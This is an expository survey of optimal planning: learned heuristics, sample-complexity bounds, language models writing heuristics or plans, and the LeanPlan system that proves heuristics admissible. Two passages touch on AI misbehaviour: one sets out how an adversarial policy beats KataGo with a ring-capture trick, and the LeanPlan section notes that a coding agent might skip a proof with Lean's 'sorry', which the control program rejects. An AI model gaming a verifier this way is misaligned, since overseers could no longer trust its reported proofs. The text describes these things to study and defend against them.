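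Beam search has weaker guarantees than A* because it never returns to a state it has discarded. It can miss the shortest solution or even every solution. *Learning Shortest Paths with Generative Flow Networks* (2026) reports that the approach of Chervov and his co-authors found no solutions to the much simpler 2 × 2 × 2 cube when the beam width W was small. With the large beam and 26 networks, 16 of the 1,000 solutions were still longer than optimal. Identifying those 16 requires an optimal solver, and the one used for this test set needs 182 GB of memory.

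### Penalising overestimates

Futuhi and Sturtevant changed the training objective so that overestimates are penalised more than underestimates. Their network outputs a probability pₖ for each possible distance k, and the heuristic uses the most probable distance. Ordinary cross-entropy training minimises −log p_h*, which depends only on the probability of the correct distance. Their cross-entropy admissibility (CEA) loss also gives credit for probability on lower distances:

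CEA = −log( Σₖ (k/h*)^β · pₖ ) − η · log p_h*, where k runs from 1 to h*

A larger β gives less credit to distances far below the true one. The second term, with a small weight η, still trains the network toward the exact distance.

Suppose the true distance is 8. One network assigns a probability of 0.4 to 8 and 0.6 to 7, while a second assigns 0.4 to 8 and 0.6 to 9. The first underestimates and the second overestimates, but both have a cross-entropy loss of 0.92. With β = 1 and η = 0.01, the CEA loss is 0.09 for the first network and 0.93 for the second.

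Futuhi and Sturtevant used this loss to compress pattern databases for the Rubik's Cube, each covering a few corner or edge pieces. This is easier than most learning problems, because each database is a complete list of correct answers. The table gives the approximate number of entries each network overestimated, calculated from the published rates. It also compares each network's average estimate with that of a conventionally compressed database of about the same size.

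| Pattern | Entries | Too high, cross-entropy | Too high, CEA | Average, full database | Average, CEA | Average, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 corners | 88,179,840 | 176,000 | 26 | 8.76 | 8.76 | 6.84 |
| 7 edges | 510,935,040 | 7.2 million | 10,200 | 8.51 | 7.45 | 6.83 |
| 6 edges | 42,577,920 | 3.8 million | 3,800 | 7.65 | 6.92 | 6.68 |
| 6 edges minus 4 edges | 42,577,920 | 6.4 million | 130 | 1.90 | 1.31 | 1.05 |

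The last row is for a network that learned only the difference between a six-edge database and a smaller four-edge one. The planner adds the network's output to the value from the four-edge database.

In Futuhi and Sturtevant's detailed results, the overestimation rate is 0.3 in a million for the corner database (about 26 of its 88,179,840 entries), 3 in a million for the difference database, 20 in a million for seven edges and 90 in a million for six. These results are slightly less favourable than their description of the rates as around one in a million for all the databases, and of the corner database as learned perfectly.

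Even one of these errors makes the heuristic inadmissible. Playing a shortest corner solution backwards from the solved cube produces a full cube whose true distance equals the database entry, so the network's estimate for that cube is too high. For other cubes with the same corners, the entry is only a lower bound, and the estimate may still be below the true distance. Each corner entry covers about 490 billion arrangements of the full cube, so 26 errors affect a very large number of states.

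The conventionally compressed databases never overestimate, because they group entries and store only the lowest value in each group, but they are less informative. A search using the CEA network for the corners generated fewer than half as many states as one using the compressed database of the same size. A program could find the network's 26 mistakes by checking all 88 million entries, but the full cube has too many states to check a heuristic for it this way.

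### What a sample of tasks can establish

When there are too many states to check, researchers can try to derive a guarantee from a sample of tasks. Sakaue and Oki (2022), in *Sample Complexity of Learning Heuristic Functions for Greedy-Best-First and A\* Search*, gave the first bounds on how many tasks this takes. They assume that all tasks share the same n states and the same goal, and come independently from one distribution D. Let C(x) be the cost of the plan that A* returns for task x, and C*(x) the optimal cost. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of N training tasks x₁, …, x_N,

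E[C(x) − C*(x)] ≤ (1/N) Σᵢ (C(xᵢ) − C*(xᵢ)) + Õ(H · √((n² + log(1/δ)) / N))

The left side is the expected excess cost on a new task from D. The first term on the right is the average excess on the training tasks, and the second allows for an unrepresentative sample. H is the largest possible excess, and Õ hides constant and logarithmic factors. The bound holds for all heuristics at once, so it remains valid even when the heuristic was fitted to the sample.

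The n² reflects how flexible the heuristic is. This flexibility is measured by the pseudo-dimension, roughly the largest number of tasks on which different heuristics can produce every combination of good and bad results. Sakaue and Oki construct n − 4 tasks, each with a shortest path of length 2. For any selection of these tasks, some heuristic makes A* return a path of length 3 on exactly those tasks and a shortest path on the others. Good results on half of the tasks therefore can't be used to predict results on the other half. If the heuristic can have a separate value for every state, the number of training tasks must grow at least in proportion to n.

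Both papers reduce the n² to n by replacing the excess cost with an upper bound that is easier to analyse. Sakaue and Oki use the total violation of consistency along an optimal path, and Futuhi and Sturtevant use the largest overestimate on it. For the Rubik's Cube, even n is far too large. Futuhi and Sturtevant therefore consider less flexible heuristics. If the heuristic depends only on a pattern database with m entries, the pseudo-dimension is at most of the order of m log n. For a neural network it is at most of the order of

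L · W · log(U + ℓ) + W · log(ℓ · |B| · (L + 1))

where W is the number of weights, L the number of hidden layers, U the number of hidden neurons, ℓ the number of possible distances and |B| the number of states needed to describe one task. The total number of states no longer appears. The corner network has about a million weights, so it can represent only a tiny fraction of the possible heuristics for the cube.

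With a pseudo-dimension of one million, reducing the error term to 1% of H still takes about ten billion solved tasks, even ignoring the hidden factors.

These results also bound only the average excess cost, E[C(x) − C*(x)] ≤ b, whereas a guarantee of optimality requires C(x) = C*(x) for every task x. A small b does limit how often solutions are suboptimal. On the Rubik's Cube, where a solution that is too long is at least two turns too long, an average excess of 0.1 turns implies that at most 5% of solutions are not the shortest. For DeepCubeA, whose average excess on the test set was 0.86 turns, the same calculation gives a maximum of 43%, close to the actual 39.7%. But the bound does not identify which solutions are suboptimal, and it covers only tasks from the same distribution. The 15 puzzle has about ten trillion states, so its 17 hardest have almost no effect on an average over random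 states.

### Heuristics written by language models

In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) had language models write heuristics as Python programs. For each domain, they sent the same prompt 25 times. It contained a description of the domain, two training tasks, example heuristics for two other domains, parts of the planner's code and a checklist of common mistakes. They also told the model in the prompt that the heuristic did not need to be admissible.

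They then ran greedy best-first search with each of the 25 candidates on 99 training tasks, with a limit of five minutes per task. They kept the candidate that solved the most tasks, used speed to break ties, and ran the winner on all the test tasks in that domain. They did not use the language model during selection or testing. All the experiments cost about $7 in total.

The test set contained 720 tasks from eight domains, most of them much larger than the training tasks. In block stacking, the largest task had 29 blocks in training and 488 in testing. The best heuristics came from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025. Every planner in the table used greedy best-first search except the first, which used no heuristic.

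| Heuristic | Planner | Tasks solved (of 720) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Pyperplan (Python) | 120 |
| FF | Pyperplan (Python) | 243 |
| FF | Fast Downward (C++) | 295 |
| Additive, the best standard heuristic tested | Fast Downward (C++) | 324 |
| Learned from training tasks by statistical methods | Fast Downward (C++) | 371 |
| Written by DeepSeek R1 | Pyperplan (Python) | 373 |

FF is a widely used heuristic based on a simplified version of the task in which facts, once true, stay true. The R1 heuristics beat it despite running on Pyperplan, a much slower planner written for teaching. Their performance varied by domain. In one where an agent must collect spanners on the way to a gate, they solved 70 of 90 tasks, while every standard heuristic solved 30. In the floor-painting domain, they solved only 4, compared with 14 for the additive heuristic.

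A bad heuristic can make these plans longer than necessary but not invalid, because the search applies only legal actions and stops only at a goal. Every action in these tasks has unit cost, so greedy search with a perfect heuristic would find a shortest plan. With an imperfect heuristic, even an admissible one, it gives no bound on plan length. The selection procedure also rewarded candidates for solving tasks quickly, regardless of plan length.

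Switching to A* would not by itself restore a guarantee, because the programs can greatly overestimate the number of actions needed. For each misplaced block, the block-stacking heuristic adds 1, plus 2 for every block above it. If all the blocks in a ten-block tower are misplaced, the total is 1 + 3 + 5 + … + 19 = 100. Putting every block on the table and rebuilding takes at most four actions per block, or 40 in total, so the heuristic is at least 60 too high.

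In practice, most plans were about as long as those found with FF, and in block stacking they were consistently shorter. The exception was Miconic, an elevator domain, where some plans had up to 1,500 steps, while FF's never exceeded 800. FF failed on some Miconic tasks, which may explain part of this difference, but the R1 plans also became longer than FF's as the tasks grew. Newer language models may well write better heuristics, but choosing the candidate that solves the most training tasks would still not limit the length of the next plan.

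### How adversaries beat superhuman Go programs

The strongest Go programs combine learning with tree search. A neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search algorithm related to UCT uses both outputs to choose which continuations to examine. The network learns from games that the program plays against itself. An idealised form of this self-play provably converges to a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

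Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested how far this holds in practice by attacking KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. They trained an adversary program only on games against a fixed copy of KataGo, and let it query KataGo's network to predict the replies. The adversary could not see the network's weights and could make only legal moves.

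The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. Wang and his co-authors then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too soon, and this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. But when they repeated the training against the protected version, they obtained a new adversary that leads KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning is typically above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

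| KataGo version | Positions searched per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4,096 | 97.3% of 1,000 games |
| Original | 1 million | 82% of 50 games |
| Original | 10 million | 72% of 50 games |
| Trained on ring positions | 32 | 0 of 50 games |
| Trained on ring positions, against a retrained adversary | 4,096 | 47% of 400 games |
| Trained on ring positions, against a retrained adversary | 100,000 | 17.5% of 40 games |

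KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. More search helps, but KataGo still lost most games to the adversary at 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The adversary itself loses to human amateurs. One member of the team, an expert player, learned the ring trick from the adversary's games and used it without computer help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

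KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the trick was under way. By May 2023, the existing adversary won only 119 of 2,050 games against the new network when the network used almost no search, and none of 50 when it searched 32 positions per move. Wang and his co-authors then trained the adversary further, using about 7% as much computation as the original KataGo network had needed, and it won regularly again with a variation of the same trick.

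KataGo had excellent average results, but its worst failures were ones that amateurs would have avoided. Self-play had rarely, if ever, produced the positions in which KataGo failed, so those positions had little effect on its training or measured strength. An adversary steers the game towards them. Planners for puzzles or deliveries usually have no such opponent, so their average results are more informative, provided that the tasks do not change.

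An adversary's win rate is only a lower bound on how exploitable a program is. Finding the true worst case would require the best possible opponent, which nobody can compute for a game with about 10¹⁷² positions. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence of safety. The adversary went from 0 wins in 50 games to winning 47% after it was retrained. Retraining took more computation per win than the first attack, and Wang and his co-authors consider it plausible that with much more adversarial training, exploiting KataGo would take an impractical amount of computation. That would protect KataGo in practice but would not prove that no winning attack exists.

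## Language models that write plans directly

A language model can also write a whole plan without a search algorithm. Unlike the search that used DeepSeek R1's heuristics, this method can produce an invalid plan, so another program has to check the result.

### How a model produces a plan

The model receives the task as text, usually the PDDL domain and task files with one or two solved examples. It works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given all the text so far. The software running the model picks a token, appends it and repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end. The probability that the model writes the plan y₁, y₂, …, yₙ for a task x is therefore

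P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

PlanGPT is a small model built only for planning. Abdelkader, Fiorino and Pellier (2026), in *A complementary study on PlanGPT*, explain that it reads the facts of the initial state and the goal, then writes the plan one action name or object name at a time. Its developers trained it on 70,000 problems, using plans from a conventional planner. This training makes plans like the examples more probable, but it doesn't guarantee that the most probable plan is optimal or even valid.

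The formula has no terms for preconditions, goals or costs. In the delivery task, a model may write "drive to the house" after "load" simply because that is a likely continuation. A* would return the direct route only after establishing that no lower-cost route exists, a check that token prediction does not include.

Recent reasoning models first write a long intermediate text in which they can track the state, try alternatives and correct mistakes. This makes a valid plan much more likely. But they generate this text in the same way as the plan, so any checks in it can also be wrong, and they may stop before considering every alternative.

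Longer plans are more likely to contain an error. If a model got each action right with 99.9% probability, independently of the others, a plan of 1,000 actions would be entirely correct only 37% of the time.

### What VAL checks

The standard program for checking plans is VAL. Howey, Long and Fox first developed it for the third International Planning Competition, where it checked several thousand plans (*VAL*, 2004). For a classical task, VAL steps through the plan from the initial state, checking each action's preconditions, and then checks whether the final state meets the goal. If an action fails, VAL reports the action and its unmet preconditions, and it can suggest repairs. It also handles continuously changing quantities, such as a battery's charge, and actions that take time.

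Checking a plan of 1,000 actions this way means visiting 1,001 states, even if the task has trillions. VAL would accept both the delivery plan of cost 6 and the one of cost 7. Confirming that a plan is optimal requires ruling out every lower-cost plan, which Bylander proved to be PSPACE-complete. Running a model 100 times and keeping the lowest-cost valid plan can reduce the cost, but it gives no lower bound on the cost of other plans.

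Validity checks also depend on the checker being correct. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, found tasks for which VAL accepted faulty plans and others on which it crashed. They wrote a replacement that supports a fragment of PDDL and used a theorem prover to verify that it implements their definition of a valid plan. It was about as fast as VAL.

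A system that discards every plan a correct checker rejects is sound, however unreliable the model is, but it is neither complete nor optimal.

### The early view that language models cannot plan

In 2023, Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues found that GPT-4, the best model they tested, produced a working plan only about 12% of the time. Performance fell further when they replaced the names of actions and objects with meaningless ones. They concluded that the models were retrieving plans similar to those in their training data, without working out what each action would do.

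Kambhampati and his colleagues argued in 2024 that language models cannot plan on their own but can help in what they called LLM-Modulo frameworks, where the model proposes a plan and external checkers test it. If the checkers find an error, they report it to the model, which tries again. The checkers are responsible for correctness, so the model only has to come up with a good proposal eventually. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) reports that, in earlier experiments, having a model criticise its own plans made them worse, while sound external checkers improved them.

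When OpenAI released o1, an early reasoning model, *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* described progress on PlanBench, a set of test tasks from the same research group, as still surprisingly slow.

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested four models of that period without built-in reasoning, among them GPT-4o, with six prompting methods. The best combination of model and method solved 31 of 40 solvable tasks. Of the plans that failed, 89% contained an action whose preconditions did not hold. The models identified unsolvable tasks in only 32 of 360 attempts, including further runs in which they acted step by step. VAL cannot check a claim that no plan exists, because that is also a claim about all plans.

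### Frontier models against competition planners

Language models can now plan, despite earlier claims that they cannot. The strongest evidence is in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025). They generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, so that models could not have seen the solutions. The tasks were also much larger than earlier ones. PlanBench's block-stacking tasks have at most 5 blocks and optimal plans of at most 16 actions, while the new block-stacking tasks have up to 477 blocks and can take more than 1,000 actions.

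Each model had one attempt per task and could not use tools. The prompt contained the PDDL files, examples from two other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. A task counted as solved if VAL accepted the plan, whatever its length. The conventional planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. Scorpion Maidu had won the competition's satisficing track.

| Domain (45 tasks each) | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, names obfuscated |
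|---|---|---|---|
| Block stacking | 29 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack (making and serving sandwiches) | 23 | 44 | 40 |
| Floor painting | 21 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic (elevator) | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers | 31 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban | 22 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner | 30 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport | 33 | 30 | 34 |
| Total (of 360) | 234 | 245 | 231 |

GPT-5 solved 205 tasks, about the same as LAMA's 204. GPT-4.1 had solved 20 and GPT-3.5 none.

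Gemini's overall lead comes from Childsnack and Spanner, whose plans repeat the same few actions. On the other six domains, Scorpion Maidu solved 181 tasks and Gemini 156. The total therefore depends on the choice of domains, but even 156 is far more than the early results would have suggested.

In the obfuscated tasks, random strings replace all meaningful names. This makes no difference to a conventional planner, but GPT-5 fell from 205 solved tasks to 152 and DeepSeek R1 from 157 to 93. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 14. Memory of similar tasks may have helped it, but recognising the domains does not seem to have been the main reason for its success. Its reasoning text shows that it often recognised four of the domains from their structure alone, yet it lost a net seven tasks in those four and a net seven in the four it never recognised.

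The comparison doesn't hold computing resources equal. The conventional planners ran on a single processor core and typically finished within seconds when they succeeded. DeepSeek R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of GPU memory, and Gemini sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens on a single task. Corrêa and colleagues say that energy use differs by orders of magnitude. More memory would presumably help the conventional planners only somewhat, because of state explosion.

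These results concern satisficing planning, and some of the plans were longer than necessary. GPT-5 wrote one valid Miconic plan with 1,729 actions, which was at least 291 too many, because LAMA solved all 45 Miconic tasks with plans of at most 1,438 actions. In block stacking, Gemini often put every block on the table first, which can add unnecessary moves. Corrêa and his co-authors write that they know of no purely generative method that guarantees optimality, and that conventional planners still have a decisive advantage in optimal planning.

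External checkers still help newer models. *GAVEL* (2026) tested a program that checks a model's plan against a graph representing the world and repairs errors. Working alone on 100 instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 24.6% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded 38.6% of the time. With the checker, both were nearly perfect, and planning took almost no extra time. Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, rose from 2.4% to 75.2%.

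### Blocksworld plans that match the optimum

In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) measured how close a model's plans come to the minimum length. They tested Gemini 3 Pro on Blocksworld, the block-stacking domain. In each standard task, some target blocks sit in different towers, usually under other blocks, and the goal is to stack them in a given order. The PDDL file lists the facts in scrambled order, so the model has to work out which blocks belong to which tower.

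Finding a shortest plan for block stacking is NP-hard in general, but these tasks have a simple formula for the optimal cost. If S is the number of target blocks and depth(b) is the number of blocks on top of target b, then

C* = Σ 2 · depth(b) + 2(S − 1)

Every block above a target has to move at least once, which takes two actions, lifting it and putting it down. Every target except the bottom one of the new tower also has to move. A plan that first clears the targets and then stacks them needs only these actions, so it is optimal. The smallest of the tasks that scale everything at once has two targets, one under seven blocks and the other under three, so the optimum is 14 + 6 + 2 = 22 actions.

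Four series of tasks grew in different ways. One added target blocks, one made the towers taller, and one increased the number of towers, their height and the number of targets together. The fourth, Interleaved Harvest, put two targets in each tower. For comparison, Bohnet and his co-authors ran LAMA and an optimal planner (A* with the admissible heuristic LM-Cut), with a limit of 60 seconds per task. The table gives the counts from the paper's detailed results.

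| Series | Tasks | Gemini: valid | Gemini: optimal | LAMA: valid | LAMA: optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More targets, one per tower | 43 | 14 | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| Taller towers, one target | 48 | 13 | 13 | 2 | 2 |
| Everything at once | 33 | 16 | 16 | 7 | 6 |
| Two targets per tower | 50 | 18 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

A* solved only the easiest single-target task. Gemini's best plan stacked 104 target blocks in 766 actions, the minimum possible. In that series, LAMA solved no task with more than 24 targets.

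The paper says in its summary that such models track the optimum "with near-perfect precision". This fairly describes the valid plans in the first three series, since 38 of the 43 were optimal. But Gemini solved only 31% of the 124 tasks in those series optimally, and only 21% in the series with more targets. The paper also says that Gemini's valid plans in that series were all optimal, but its appendix includes a valid plan of 456 actions for a task with 34 targets, where 268 would have been enough.

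In the interleaved series, clearing one tower at a time no longer leads to an optimal plan, because the planner sometimes has to move a target straight from its old tower to the new one to save actions. Bohnet and colleagues report that Gemini solved about 58% of these tasks, the same as in the standard series, but only 10% optimally, and that its valid plans were typically 25–35% longer than optimal. The detailed results support the figures for optimality and plan length, but they show valid plans for only 36% of the interleaved tasks and 33% of the standard ones. With 8 and 10 towers, LAMA found optimal plans, while Gemini's were 31% and 25% longer than optimal. Gemini did better than LAMA on larger tasks, including eight that LAMA could not solve in time.

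This does not mean that Gemini has overcome the computational difficulty of optimal planning, because a short program written for the standard tasks could apply the same rule as the formula and produce an optimal plan almost immediately. LAMA and A* had to search without that rule, and they had one minute, compared with the thirty that Corrêa and his co-authors allowed. Gemini apparently found the rule without being told it, which is an achievement for a general-purpose model. In successful plans, it used about 47 reasoning tokens per action regardless of plan length, as one would expect if it was carrying out a known procedure step by step. Ruling out alternatives by search would normally take far more work as the tasks grew.

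A plan can therefore be optimal without coming with a guarantee. In the series with more targets, Gemini's plan was optimal for 24 targets, 70% longer than optimal for 34, optimal for 49 and invalid for 99. Its plans all have the same format, and a user without the formula could not tell which ones were optimal. According to the published summary of its reasoning for the 22-action task, Gemini checked whether the plan could be shorter and correctly concluded that it could not, but such a statement is only as reliable as the rest of the model's output. The proof comes from the formula, which the researchers derived for this restricted kind of task.

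### Newer models on sliding puzzles

In sliding puzzles, the gap between valid and optimal plans is much wider. Cheng and Ling (2026), in *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles*, tested seven models in October 2026 on 4 × 4 boards, some with blocked cells. They asked for a shortest solution and allowed no tools. Each model had three attempts at each of 320 boards with optimal solutions of 10 to 40 moves and 80 boards with optimal solutions of 50 or 60 moves.

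Cheng and Ling chose boards whose optimal solution length is easy to prove. They counted the steps from each tile to its goal cell and added them up. A move shifts one tile by one cell, so it can reduce this sum by at most 1, and no solution can have fewer moves than the sum. They built each board by working backwards from the goal, using only moves that increased the sum by 1. Reversing those moves gives a solution whose length equals the sum, so it is optimal.

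| Model | Valid, 10–40 moves | Optimal, 10–40 moves | Average excess, 10–40 | Average excess, 50–60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra (OpenAI) | 100% | 26.7% | 8.3 moves | 70.8 moves |
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 100% | 24.0% | 9.7 moves | 80.3 moves |
| Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 100% | 10.1% | 13.0 moves | 99.2 moves |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 83.5% | 0% | 28.4 moves | 182.5 moves |
| Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | 56.0% | 0.8% | 19.8 moves | 144.6 moves |

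The excess is an average over valid solutions only, which flatters the weakest models because they mostly solve the short boards.

The three strongest models solved every board, but the best of them found a shortest solution only about a quarter of the time. On the harder boards, its solutions were more than twice as long as necessary. The boards also suit A* unusually well, because if A* uses the same sum as its heuristic, it never has to expand a state reached by a move that didn't reduce the sum.

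The most likely reason for the difference from Blocksworld is that an obvious method solves the standard Blocksworld tasks optimally, while obvious methods for sliding puzzles, such as placing one tile after another, waste many moves. Reliability also varies between kinds of puzzle. In *MindTopo* (2026), which uses puzzles about mazes, knots and other spatial structures, GPT-6 Astra solved 82% of the easy planning tasks but only 18% of the hard ones.

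Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, offer another possible explanation. They gave open models with up to 27 billion parameters 1,040 questions about planning tasks. Larger model size and longer reasoning improved answers about whether an action is possible and what it changes, but helped much less with questions about which facts can ever become true and which states can be reached. Ruling out a shorter plan requires this kind of judgment, since it means showing that no sequence of fewer actions can reach the goal. The study did not test optimality directly, and the largest current models may not share this weakness.

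Researchers could identify optimal plans in both Blocksworld and the sliding puzzles because they had selected tasks with a known formula for the minimum plan length. Most tasks have no such formula, so Pereira and colleagues instead have the language model write a heuristic and a proof that the heuristic never overestimates, then use A* to find the plan.

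## Learned heuristics with proofs of optimality

Three methods let a planner use learning without losing the guarantee of optimality. The first is to prove that the learned heuristic is admissible. The second, which is simpler, is to let the learned component make only choices that cannot cause an overestimate. The third is to have the planner output evidence that each plan is optimal, which a separate program can check.

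### Learning to choose abstractions

A pattern database never overestimates, whichever variables it keeps. A program that chooses patterns badly therefore makes A* slower, but the plans are still optimal.

In *LLM-Evolved Pattern Generators for Optimal Classical Planning*, Phung, Drexler and colleagues (2026) had a language model write Python functions, aiming for one per domain that reads any task and returns a collection of patterns. Scorpion, a leading optimal planner, then builds the pattern databases and combines them by saturated cost partitioning, which keeps the sum of their estimates admissible.

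The procedure starts with a naive function that puts each goal fact into a pattern of its own. It then repeats these steps 100 times:

1. Pick an existing function and send it to the language model, Kimi K2.5, together with some of the best functions so far. The model returns a modified version.
2. Run the planner with the new function on the training tasks, from easiest to hardest, and stop at the first failure.
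3. Score the function by how many states A* expanded and how long the search took. On the logarithmic scale for expansions, 100 earn full marks, 10,000 earn half and a million earn none.
4. Compare the function with the stored one whose behaviour is most similar, and keep the better of the two.

The collection stays varied because a new function competes only with a similar one. Most of the improvement came in the first five rounds, but in six of the seven domains the best function appeared in round 50 or later.

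Phung and her co-authors tested the final functions on 30 new tasks per domain, with three minutes for each task. They compared the functions with two standard methods that work on any domain. One uses every non-redundant pattern of up to three facts, and the other keeps only small patterns that improve the cost partitioning. They also tried a scrambled version of the evolved patterns, with random facts replacing all the non-goal facts.

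| Domain (30 tasks each) | All small patterns | Selected small patterns | Evolved, scrambled | Evolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block stacking | 16 | 16 | 12 | 16 |
| Childsnack | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Floor painting | 5 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Miconic (elevator) | 20 | 19 | 3 | 4 |
| Rovers | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Satellite | 16 | 15 | 5 | 16 |
| Transport | 12 | 11 | 10 | 13 |
| Total (of 210) | 75 | 74 | 41 | 61 |

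The scrambled patterns did much worse, so the language model had found facts that belong together. The standard methods still solved more tasks overall, but only because of Miconic, where small patterns already capture most of what matters. On the other domains, the evolved patterns solved 57 tasks and each standard method solved 55.

The evolved patterns usually gave less accurate estimates than the full set of small patterns, but took less time to evaluate. On the 40 tasks that every method solved, there were 1,230 evolved patterns in total, compared with 49,157 in the full set. The three-minute limit probably also helped the evolved patterns, because the selective method can spend up to 100 seconds per task choosing its patterns.

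Barral and colleagues keep the patterns fixed and learn how to divide the cost of each action between them. For every action, a neural network gives each pattern i a score Sᵢ, and a function called softmax turns the scores into shares of the cost:

shareᵢ = exp(Sᵢ) / (exp(S₁) + exp(S₂) + … + exp(Sₙ))

The shares always add up to 1, as cost partitioning requires, so even an untrained network would give an admissible heuristic. Training it on optimal partitions only makes the estimates higher.

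The optimal plan for the van that delivers two parcels costs 8. Suppose the network scores both patterns equally for driving and, for handling a parcel, scores that parcel's own pattern 3 and the other 0. The shares for handling are then about 0.95 and 0.05. Each pattern contributes 0.95 + 2 + 0.95 = 3.9, for a total of about 7.8. The total can't quite reach 8 with these driving shares, because softmax never gives a pattern the whole cost of an action.

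This method was slow. Its four versions solved between 133 and 137 of the 348 test tasks, compared with 285 for saturated cost partitioning, even though the network ran on a powerful graphics processor. The network took only 3.4% of the time spent evaluating states. Most of the rest was spent preparing its inputs and recomputing the pattern heuristics with the new costs. Those parts did not use the graphics processor, so a better implementation could be considerably faster.

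### How LeanPlan produces a proof

Both methods can produce only heuristics from a family already proved admissible. LeanPlan, which Pereira and colleagues introduced in October 2026, lets the language model write any heuristic, as long as it also proves that the heuristic is admissible. The name comes from Lean 4, a programming language for writing both programs and mathematical proofs about them.

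LeanPlan develops a heuristic once for each domain:

1. A conventional program translates the PDDL domain into Lean definitions.
2. A coding agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, receives these definitions, a set of training tasks and a library of general lemmas. It writes a heuristic, a proof and a list of the assumptions that the proof makes about tasks.
3. The agent compiles its work, runs the planner on the training tasks and revises whatever fails. One of its tools searches reachable states for violations of consistency, so it can discover that a claim is false before spending time on a proof.
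4. When the agent thinks it can't improve the heuristic any further, a separate control program rebuilds everything and decides whether to accept it.

The agent has to prove two statements:

- h(s) = 0 for every reachable goal state s.
- h(s) ≤ c(a) + h(s′) for every action a, with cost c(a), that leads from a reachable state s to a state s′.

Together, these conditions imply that the heuristic is admissible, meaning it never overestimates in any reachable state. They are easier to prove directly than admissibility because each concerns a single state or action, whereas admissibility concerns every plan from a state.

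Lean's kernel, a small program, checks whether the proof is correct by testing each step against the rules of logic. The result does not depend on whether a person or a language model wrote the proof, or on how many attempts failed before it. The proof is about the same function that A* runs, so the verified heuristic cannot differ from the one in the code.

An agent might try to bypass the proof, for example with Lean's "sorry" command, which lets a user leave a proof blank and fill it in later. The control program rejects any candidate that contains "sorry" or one of a few similar commands, or that adds a new axiom.

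A heuristic that always returns 0 is easy to prove admissible but gives A* no guidance. A heuristic is therefore accepted only if it also lets LeanPlan solve at least as many training tasks as Scorpion and expand fewer states in total on the tasks that both solve.

The proof covers tasks of any size that satisfy its assumptions. These assumptions are necessary because PDDL permits tasks that make no sense. For example, an elevator task could give one passenger two destinations. The elevator would need to visit only one of them, so a heuristic that counted both could overestimate.

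LeanPlan turns the assumptions into yes/no checks and runs them on each new task before searching. If a check fails, LeanPlan does not use the heuristic. The agent chooses the assumptions, but every training task must satisfy them, so it cannot simply exclude the difficult cases. Once the control program has accepted a heuristic, new tasks require no further proofs or calls to the language model.

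### An elevator heuristic

In Miconic, a lift takes passengers to their floors. Moving the lift from one floor to any other costs 1, and so does letting one passenger on or off. The agent arrived at the heuristic

h(s) = 2|W| + |R| + |F|

where W is the set of passengers waiting, R is the set of passengers in the lift, and F is the set of floors where someone still has to get on or off, leaving out the lift's current floor. The bars stand for the number of elements in each set. A waiting passenger needs two more actions and a riding passenger needs one, while each floor in F needs at least one move.

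Suppose the lift is at floor 1, and two passengers at floors 2 and 3 want to go to floor 1. Then |W| = 2, |R| = 0 and F contains floors 2 and 3, so the estimate is 4 + 0 + 2 = 6. The true cost is 7, for two boardings, two exits and three moves. The heuristic does not count the move back to floor 1 because the lift starts there.

A* finds the missing move when it expands the first state. Nobody is waiting at floor 1, so the lift has to move first. If it goes to floor 2, F contains floors 1 and 3, and the estimate is still 6. The move has cost 1, so f is 7. Going to floor 3 also gives an f of 7, and going anywhere else gives a higher value. This expansion therefore rules out every plan of cost 6.

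To prove consistency, the agent has to show that no action lowers the estimate by more than 1:

- A move removes at most one floor from F, the one where the lift arrives.
- Boarding turns a waiting passenger into a riding one, which lowers 2|W| + |R| by 1. It removes nothing from F, because F already leaves out the current floor.
- Getting off lowers |R| by 1 and also removes nothing from F.

At the goal, all three sets are empty, so the estimate is 0. The full Lean proof is much longer because it also has to establish facts that a human reader would take for granted, such as that the lift is never on two floors at once.

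Other heuristics also recognise dead ends. In Spanner, a worker walks along a one-way path to a gate and collects spanners, each of which can tighten only one nut. The estimate is L + max(0, L − C) + D, where L is the number of loose nuts, C is the number of usable spanners the worker carries, and D is the number of steps to the gate. With three loose nuts, one usable spanner and four steps left, that gives 3 + 2 + 4 = 9. If only one more spanner lies ahead, the worker will end up one short, so A* can discard the state.

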